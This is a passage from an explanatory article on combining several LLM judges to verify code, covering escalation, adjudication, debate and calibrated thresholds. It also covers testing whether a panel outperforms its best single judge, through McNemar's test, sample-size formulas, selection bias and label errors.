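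The difficulty was picking the right programs from the pool. One kind of rule scores each program by its total similarity to the other candidates for the same problem and picks the programs with the highest scores. Such rules tended to pick common but incorrect programs, a tendency the researchers call the "popularity trap". If six of ten models write programs that miss the same special case, those programs resemble one another and can outscore a correct program.

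A rule that favoured dissimilar programs achieved up to 95% of the possible gain. But it could pick several programs per problem, and a varied selection is more likely to include one that passes the tests. A panel that must accept or reject a single program doesn't have this advantage, but it can check a lone objection before outvoting it. If the objecting judge gives an input on which the program should fail, running the program on that input takes very little compute.

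Models from different developers can still agree on a wrong answer. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 46 GPQA questions. Both were wrong on 14, and on 10 of those they chose the same wrong option, compared with about five expected by chance.

### Rejecting or testing the disputed items

Rejecting every disputed item is the same as applying the unanimous rule, and it needs no further checks. It works well if most disputed items are incorrect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of automatic checkers used to train language models, cites a study in which most were incorrect, apparently because the checkers were too lenient.

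Judges that reject too much produce the opposite pattern, in which most disputes concern correct items. In Farrag's study, the six current models rejected 10.6% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the buggy ones. If two judges had these rates and erred independently, and half the programs were correct, about nine in ten disputes would concern correct programs. A team should therefore label a sample of its disputed items before deciding whether to reject them all.

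More tests can settle a dispute with evidence of how the program behaves, but the tests may be wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests that models wrote for bug fixes rejected a correct fix. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) had 15 models write tests for engineering simulations. A test succeeded if it accepted a correct program and rejected the known faulty ones. Success rates ranged from 34.7% to 82.6%, with GPT-6 Astra the highest. Skill at writing code was a poor basis for choosing a model to write tests, since Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing the simulations but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded.

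It also matters whether the tester shares the programmer's misunderstanding. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 incorrect programs that coding agents had submitted after checking their own work. For 28.5% of them, the agent's tests contained the same error as the program, so more tests built on that error would not have exposed it.

In an exploratory trial, one model wrote the program and another tested it without seeing the source code. With Astra as programmer and Fable as tester, 92.9% of the programs were correct, compared with 82.4% when Astra worked alone and ran no code. Some of that gain may come simply from being able to run and revise the program.

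### An example of escalation

Escalation means passing disputed items to a more expensive judge or a person. Suppose two judges, each costing $0.01 per program, check 1,000 programs. They agree on 800 and are right on 760 of those (95%). On the other 200, the better of the two is right on 120 (60%). A stronger judge costs $0.10 per program and is right on 97% of the programs the first two agree on and 75% of the ones they dispute. A human reviewer costs $5 per program and is right on 90% of the disputed ones.

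| | Right on the 800 agreed | Right on the 200 disputed | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better cheap judge alone | 760 | 120 | 88.0% | $10 |
| Both cheap judges, 20% escalated to the stronger judge | 760 | 150 | 91.0% | $40 |
| Stronger judge alone | 776 | 150 | 92.6% | $100 |
| Both cheap judges, 20% escalated to a person | 760 | 180 | 94.0% | $1,020 |

In general, if the judges disagree on a share d of the items,

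accuracy = (1 − d) × accuracy on agreed items + d × accuracy of whoever settles the rest

cost per item = cost of the first judges + d × cost of settling one item

Escalating disputed programs to the stronger judge gains 30 correct verdicts over using the better cheap judge alone, for an extra $30. Sending them to a person instead gains another 30 for a further $980, or about $33 each. That is worthwhile if a wrong verdict does more than $33 of harm.

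Reviewing every disputed program perfectly would raise accuracy to at most 96%, because the two cheap judges are both wrong about 40 of the programs they agree on. Finding each of these errors by hand would take about 20 reviews, or $100. Reviewing a random sample of 100 programs on which the judges agree would cost $500 and give a rough estimate of the number of shared errors.

To decide whether escalation will help, the team has to measure the stronger judge's accuracy on the disputed programs, because its overall accuracy is not enough. If it were right on only 55% of the disputed programs, its overall accuracy would be 88.6%, slightly above the better cheap judge's 88.0%, but escalating those programs to it would lower accuracy to 87.0%.

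Ding found that escalation failed in this way on GPQA. Sending questions with low agreement to a more expensive model gave at most 36% accuracy, while using GPT-4.1 mini for every question gave 40%. The full GPT-4.1, which cost more than mini, reached only 33% by itself.

The share of items escalated also depends on the panel. Kohli's nine judges weren't unanimous on 68% of items. Instead of escalating all of those, it might be simpler to have the stronger judge check everything.

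### An adjudicator that may overrule the majority

A stronger judge can decide from the original evidence alone or also read what the other judges wrote. Hamdi and colleagues took the second approach when they classified what had gone wrong in the 249 failed programs. Three judges, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, independently assigned labels such as "inadequate test coverage". The researchers kept the labels if all three judges chose exactly the same ones, which happened in 104 cases. They sent the other 145 to GPT-6 Astra, along with the three judges' reasons.

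Disagreement was this common partly because the judges had to match on all six main labels. If three judges agreed on each label 86% of the time, independently of the other labels, they would agree on all six only about 40% of the time. A panel that gives a single accept-or-reject verdict should need an adjudicator less often.

Astra received the full record of each case, along with the three judges' labels, reasons and notes of uncertainty. The researchers removed the judges' names and told Astra not to count votes or defer to any one judge. Astra could also add a label that all three had missed. Not counting votes makes sense when judges share errors, because agreement between two of them may then be weak evidence against the third.

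An adjudicator told to ignore the majority may still be influenced by it, because it reads the majority's arguments. A team can test this on labelled cases by counting how often the adjudicator overrules the majority and how often it is right to do so. The team can also run the adjudicator without the other judges' verdicts and compare the results. Neither check helps with unanimous cases, because they never reach the adjudicator.

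### Letting the judges debate

In a debate, the judges see one another's reasoning and can change their verdicts. Laddha and colleagues tested debate with groups of three of their small judges. The judges first gave independent verdicts, then criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided. One item could therefore take up to 18 responses.

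| Members of the debate | Accuracy after debate | Strongest member alone | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini, three copies | 86.92% | 87.61% | −0.69 |
| Qwen3-4B, three copies | 87.04% | 87.81% | −0.77 |
| Different models, best group | 84.52% | 87.81% | −3.29 |

The three copies of the same model differed only in how random their responses were. Including weaker models may explain some of the mixed group's loss, but it explains the copies' loss less well. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict leaves the judges little to discuss, so a confident wrong verdict can persuade a judge with the right answer to change it.

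The tests covered only one form of debate and only small models. Debates about code might be more accurate if the judges could run the code, because they could then check each other's claims that it fails on a given input. Until someone shows such a gain, debate is hard to justify when the strongest judge is more accurate alone and needs a fraction of the calls.

### A guarantee for the items that the judges decide

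Escalation requires a rule for when a judge is confident enough to decide. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) develops one that limits the error rate on the items the judges decide. In its selection task, judges chose the better of two responses, and a choice counted as correct if it matched the majority of human annotators.

One method measures a model's confidence by giving it up to five prompts, each with different examples of human choices, and averaging its answers. If the average is below a threshold, the item goes to a stronger model. If no model is confident enough, the item stays undecided.

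The procedure sets each judge's threshold using labelled calibration items. It starts with a very strict threshold, counts the items the judge would decide and the judge's errors on them, and uses these counts to calculate an upper limit on the true error rate. It then loosens the threshold step by step for as long as this limit stays within the allowed rate.

For example, suppose the allowed error rate is 10% and the calculation may be wrong 10% of the time. If a judge decides 100 calibration items, five errors are acceptable but six are too many. A judge with a true error rate of 10% would make six or fewer errors 11.7% of the time, so six errors are not strong enough evidence that its rate is lower. A judge that made no errors would need to decide at least 22 calibration items.

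Jung and colleagues prove that the true error rate on decided items is within the limit with at least the chosen probability. To use several judges in sequence, they calibrate each judge on the items that earlier judges left undecided and divide the allowed chance of exceeding the limit equally among the judges. The error rate of the whole sequence is a weighted average of the judges' error rates, so it stays within the limit if each judge's rate does.

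One study tested a sequence of three older models, Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on conversations from Chatbot Arena, with a target of 85% agreement with people. GPT-4 alone agreed with people on about 78% of all items. The sequence gave verdicts on 63.2% of the items and agreed with people on 85.8% of those. It met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, and only 17.5% of its verdicts came from GPT-4.

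As with the unanimous items above, most of the gain in accuracy comes from leaving out hard items. Using five prompts also cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every item. With one prompt, the sequence cost a third less than GPT-4 and still decided 60.9% of the items.

The safety margin in the thresholds made the results reliable. Without it, using a threshold that only just met the target on the calibration items, GPT-4 decided 60.9% of the items but met the target in only 54.4% of the splits.

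The proof assumes that the calibration items come from the same source as the new ones. The method also relies on the error rate generally rising as the threshold loosens. In a test on responses from models absent from the calibration data, the method still met the 85% target in 91% of splits, but it decided only 55.4% of the items. Moving from short contest programs to whole software projects could be a much larger shift.

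The guarantee also covers only the average error rate, not the rate for each class. If 95% of programs are correct, a judge that accepts every program has a 5% error rate, so it meets a 10% limit without finding any bugs. A team could instead calibrate only on incorrect programs, which would limit the false accept rate but require enough programs labelled as incorrect.

The items that the judges left undecided may be hard for people too. With a 90% target, an average of 81.5% of annotators chose the majority answer on these items, compared with 90.2% on the others. When reviewers of a program are similarly divided, the specification may be ambiguous, and clarifying it could help more than asking another judge.

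## Testing whether the combination beats its best member

A panel can raise accuracy on one kind of work and lower it on another, so a team should test its panel on its own programs before paying for it. The test has five steps:

1. Collect items from the system whose output the judges will check, and label them without looking at the judges' verdicts.
2. Divide the items into a tuning set and a test set, keeping all items for the same problem on the same side.
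3. On the tuning set, choose the best single judge and its threshold, then choose the panel and its rule.
4. Write down both choices, the measure of success and the smallest gain that would justify the cost.
5. Run the judge and the panel on the test set once, and compare their verdicts item by item.

Public benchmarks are a poor source of items for the first step. On Farrag's short programs, current models had a J of about 0.88. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested ten current models as reviewers of 2,180 model-written implementations. Half were wrong, and each wrong one was paired with a correct one that the same model had written for the same request. None of the ten had a J above 0.15.

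The second step keeps problems together because datasets often contain several programs for one problem. Farrag found that 533 pairs of programs from MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, covered only 91 requirements. Dividing such pairs at random would put most requirements on both sides of the split, and a learned rule could then score well by recognising them.

The number of labels limits how complex the combining rule can be. Six judges can produce 64 patterns of verdicts, so 300 tuning items would average fewer than five per pattern. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) therefore recommends choosing the panel's size based on how many labels are available for fitting and checking it.

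### The luck of the best candidate

Suppose a team tries 16 panels that are all exactly 80% accurate and scores each on the same 200 items. Some will score above 80% by luck, and the team will pick the luckiest. For equally accurate panels, the winner's score exceeds its true accuracy by about

c × √(p(1 − p) / n) × √(1 − r)

where p is the accuracy, n the number of items and r the correlation between the panels' chance errors in measured accuracy. The factor c is the average of the largest of several standard normal values, which is 1.03 for four panels and 1.77 for 16. If r is zero, the winner appears to be 85% accurate. If r is 0.5, which is more realistic for panels with members in common, it still appears to be 83.5% accurate.

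In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured this error in models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept the version that scored best. The final score exceeded accuracy on new items by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. These models reused the same items over many rounds, so a team that chooses a panel only once should see a smaller error.

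Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, studied choosing one option from a shortlist of prompts and similar configurations. Their averages imply that the winner scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher when they used the same items for choosing and scoring than when they used separate ones. This difference is small, but many of the reported gains from panels are no larger.

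The best single judge also benefits from luck, but usually less, because there are fewer judges than possible panels. For example, Ullah and Serwadda compared 63 committees drawn from only six judges.

Scoring the winner on new items removes this bias, but the score is still noisy. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 64 new items were enough to remove the average bias, yet individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. If a team sees the test results and then tries another panel, it is using the test set for tuning and needs new items for the final comparison.

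A team with few labels can repeat the whole procedure over many random divisions of the labeled items and average the results. The average estimates how well this way of choosing a panel works, not how accurate one particular panel is. Because the divisions share items, ten of them don't provide ten times as much evidence as one.

### Giving the single judge the same advantages

A stricter rule nearly always makes the accepted items look better, whether or not it uses several judges. Here is an invented example with 500 correct and 500 incorrect programs:

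| | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best judge, usual threshold | 450 | 50 | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Panel, unanimous rule | 350 | 15 | 95.9% | 36.5% |
| Best judge, stricter threshold | 370 | 15 | 96.1% | 38.5% |

When the judge's threshold is set so that it accepts as many incorrect programs as the panel does, the judge accepts 20 more correct ones. The panel's apparent gain of almost six points in precision comes from comparing it with the judge at its usual threshold.

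The comparison should therefore hold one rate equal. A team that has set a limit on the bugs it will let through can match false accept rates, while a team whose human reviewers can read only a fixed number of rejected programs can match coverage. Because the team sets the thresholds on the tuning set, the rates will differ slightly on the test set, so it helps to report the judge's results at neighbouring thresholds too.

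The reviewers in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* differed widely in strictness but not much in skill. Seven lenient models, including four Claude models, accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong implementations. Three strict models, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct ones.

A judge must give a score for its threshold to be adjustable. If it gives only verdicts, the team can run it several times and use the number of acceptances as the score. A second control is to run the best judge as many times as the panel has members, because some of the panel's gain comes from averaging out chance errors, which repeated runs of one judge can also do. When Farrag's models judged the same correct programs twice, 28 of 167 initial rejections became acceptances.

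Two methods can make the same number of calls but use different amounts of computation, as in Song's comparison of two reviewers. A single state annotation, for example, uses far more tokens than a direct answer. The third control is therefore the best single judge that fits within the panel's budget, which may be a larger model or the same model with written reasoning. A panel isn't worth running if it loses to this judge, even if it beats one that uses less computation.

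### McNemar's test

Suppose the test set has 500 programs, and the panel and the best judge give these verdicts:

| | Judge right | Judge wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel right | 400 | 30 | 430 |
| Panel wrong | 18 | 52 | 70 |
| Total | 418 | 82 | 500 |

The panel is 86.0% accurate and the judge 83.6%. McNemar's test (1947) uses only the 48 programs on which exactly one of them is right, because the other 452 don't show which is better. The panel is right on 30 of the 48 and the judge on 18. If the two were equally accurate, each would be equally likely to be the one that is right on any of these programs, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur 11% of the time.

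A common approximation uses the statistic

(30 − 18)² / (30 + 18) = 3.0

which corresponds to a probability of 8%. Neither version reaches the usual 5% level. With 48 disputed programs, the exact test would need a split of at least 32 to 16.

The best estimate of the gain is 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 5.1. The data are compatible with no gain and with a gain worth paying for, so this result doesn't show that the panel and the judge are equally good. The team needs more items to distinguish between these possibilities.

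The approximate and exact versions of the test can give p-values on opposite sides of the 5% significance level, so a team should choose the version in advance. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two language models that differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximation gave a p-value of 4.9%, and the exact test gave 5.4%.

The exact test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six disputed items, as *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out. With only five, all of them would favour the same side by chance 6.25% of the time. Six out of six in the panel's favour is a gain of 10 percentage points on a test set of 60 items.

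The test also assumes that the team chose both candidates beforehand. Hu and Tang note that the 5% guarantee no longer holds if a team picks the best of several candidates and then tests it on the same items. A team that tests several panels on the test set needs a stricter significance level for each one. Kotawala calculates that the standard correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number of items required.

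### How many items the test needs

Power is the probability that a test detects a gain of a given size. Kotawala gives the standard formula for the number of items, which for 80% power at the 5% level becomes

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

where g is the gain in accuracy and d is the share of items on which exactly one of the two is right. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a gain of two percentage points when the panel and the judge differ on a tenth of the items, N is 7.85 × (0.10 − 0.0004) / 0.0004, or about 1,950. In practice that means about 2,000 labelled items, of which the panel alone would get about 120 right and the judge alone about 80.

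| Share of items on which they differ | Gain of 1 point | Gain of 2 points | Gain of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 970 | 240 |
| 10% | 7,840 | 1,950 | 480 |
| 20% | 15,690 | 3,920 | 970 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many items. It also takes more items when a larger share of them is disputed, because disputed items add noise. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of questions about videos, a gain of 3.0 points was more informative than one of 3.5 points on the same number of items because fewer of the items were disputed.

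If a panel and its best judge differ on a tenth of the items, a test on 1,000 items needs a gain of at least 2.8 points to reach 80% power. Kohli's panel led by 0.2 points on MNLI. Saldivar and Slivinski compared their rules on 185 exam answers. With the same rate of disagreement, a test of that size would need a gain of about 6.5 points.

For accept-or-reject verdicts, the final comparison needs far fewer labels than these numbers imply. When the panel and the judge give the same verdict on a program, they are both right or both wrong, so labelling that program doesn't affect the measured difference in their accuracy. A team can run both on 2,000 unlabelled programs and then label only the 200 or so on which they disagree. These labels are enough to measure the gain in accuracy, but measuring the change in the false accept rate also requires an estimate of how many of the 2,000 programs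 are incorrect.

Several programs for the same problem count for less than the same number of unrelated ones. The required number grows by the factor

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of programs per problem and ICC is the correlation, within a problem, of the difference between the panel's and the judge's results. With ten programs per problem and an ICC of 0.1, the team would need 1.9 times as many, or about 3,700 instead of 1,950. For one pair of models on MMLU-Pro, Kotawala found that allowing for questions on the same subject raised the requirement from 432 to 13,621.

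Standard sample-size calculators can also mislead. Many are made for two separate groups of items, and users may try to adapt the result by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the two systems. In Kotawala's example, three common tools or formulas gave 515 items after this adjustment, but the correct number was 1,028.

### When the labels are wrong

Most labels for code come from running tests, which can pass faulty programs if they are incomplete and fail valid programs if they are too strict. A judge that correctly rejects a faulty program that passed the tests appears to have made a false rejection, and a judge that correctly accepts a valid program that failed them appears to have made a false accept.

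*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes how both problems affected the SWE-bench benchmark. In one screening, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 of its tasks and flagged 61.1% for tests that could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed, but a year later 26 of them still had tests that accepted wrong fixes.

Tests that models write are often too strict. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, had 19 models write programs that check the work of AI agents, including code changes. These checkers rejected 79% to 96% of invalid solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of valid ones. In the records they analysed, about nine in ten false rejections came from checkers that rejected every solution to a task. Running a checker on one solution known to be correct would expose this failure.

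Farrag's replication, which collected answers in November 2026, measured how much auditing the labels changes a judge's apparent error. The released tests for MBPP defined their checks but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 labelled buggy. Once Farrag made the checks run, none of those 252 passed, and 26 of the 533 supposedly correct programs failed. The tests for QuixBugs, another of the benchmarks, did run, but 35 of its 40 buggy programs passed them.

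Farrag first removed programs whose labels disagreed with the strongest available tests, and those that the tests couldn't assess. Checking the remaining programs against their written requirements then exposed defects in 79 more that had counted as correct. Some of the Java programs, for example, gave wrong answers when an integer became too large. The table shows the share of correct programs that the six models rejected:

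| Labels | Direct answer | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| As released, Python only | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| After the first audit, Python and Java | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| After checking the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% |
| Same, but ignoring defects at numeric limits | 5.0% | 8.7% |

Asking for an explanation and a fix appeared to worsen results by 5.4 points after the first audit, but by only 2.2 after the second. Label errors therefore affected the comparison between the two prompts as well as the error rates. The last row shows that the result also depends on whether a program that fails only on extremely large numbers is counted as faulty.

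The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag searched for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. A faulty program that every model accepted would usually still count as a correct program that they were right to accept. The same shortcut could bias a comparison between a panel and a single judge. An auditor who checks only the programs that the panel rejected can find that some apparent false rejections were right, but will miss the faulty programs that the panel accepted.

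It is better to audit every program on which the panel and the judge disagree, without telling the auditor which of them accepted it. The label determines which of the two is counted as correct, so a few wrong labels can change the result. In the example with 48 such programs, the panel is counted as correct on 30 and the judge on 18, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.11. If three of the judge's 18 were due to wrong labels, the true split would be 33 to 15 and the p-value would fall to 0.013. If three of the panel's 30 were due to wrong labels, the true split would be 27 to 21 and the p-value would rise to 0.47.

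Errors that the panel shares with its best member don't affect the comparison between them, but they do affect how accurate both appear. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 confident errors by one automated judge of texts. When three language models judged the same items, they gave the same wrong verdict in 218 of 252 cases, compared with about 121 expected. Of the 84 errors, 72 came from datasets with several human raters per item, and the raters had been unanimous on only five of those 72 items. A team should check the labels on the items all its judges get wrong before concluding that the judges share a blind spot.

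### When to repeat the test

A test result applies to the judges and the source of programs that were tested. If a different model writes the code, the mistakes change, and a different judge may be best. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found this in a related task, where a reviewer could revise a draft. When Claude reviewed code by GPT-5.5, it repaired 26 failing programs and broke 5 working ones. When GPT-5.5 reviewed code by Claude Opus 4.7, it repaired 3 and broke 13.

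The type of program affects a judge's accuracy even when the code-writing model and the judge stay the same. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026), Qwen3-Coder wrote programs and judged them without written reasoning. Its balanced accuracy was 74.4% on contest problems and 58.3% on practical tasks that use software libraries. The published figures imply that it accepted about 80% of the correct programs in both cases, while its false accept rate rose from 31% on the contest problems to 65% on the practical tasks. A panel rule tuned on the contest problems would therefore be much too lenient for the practical tasks.

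Signals that indicate which verdicts to trust can fail in the same way. Campos and colleagues trained several predictors on the contest problems to recognise Qwen3-Coder's wrong verdicts, but all of them did slightly worse than chance on the practical tasks. A team that uses such a signal to decide which programs need a second judge has to retest it too.

Whether a panel beats its best member can change when one judge is replaced, even by a model from the same developer. In Farrag's measurements after the first audit, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6% of the correct programs and Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% when asked for an explanation and a fix. A panel that improves on Haiku might well do worse than Opus alone. The best judge can also change with the question. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best at checking whether summaries were faithful to their source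 but among the worst at checking whether they were complete.

A provider may also update a model without changing its name. Song recorded the models requested but could not confirm which versions answered. A team can detect such changes by regularly running each judge on a fixed set of programs. Some verdicts will change even without an update. When Farrag's models answered 3,341 requests twice, 2.6% of the verdicts differed. A much higher rate would be a reason to repeat the full comparison. If the code-writing model has changed, the team needs newly labelled programs for the comparison, because the old ones contain the previous model's mistakes.
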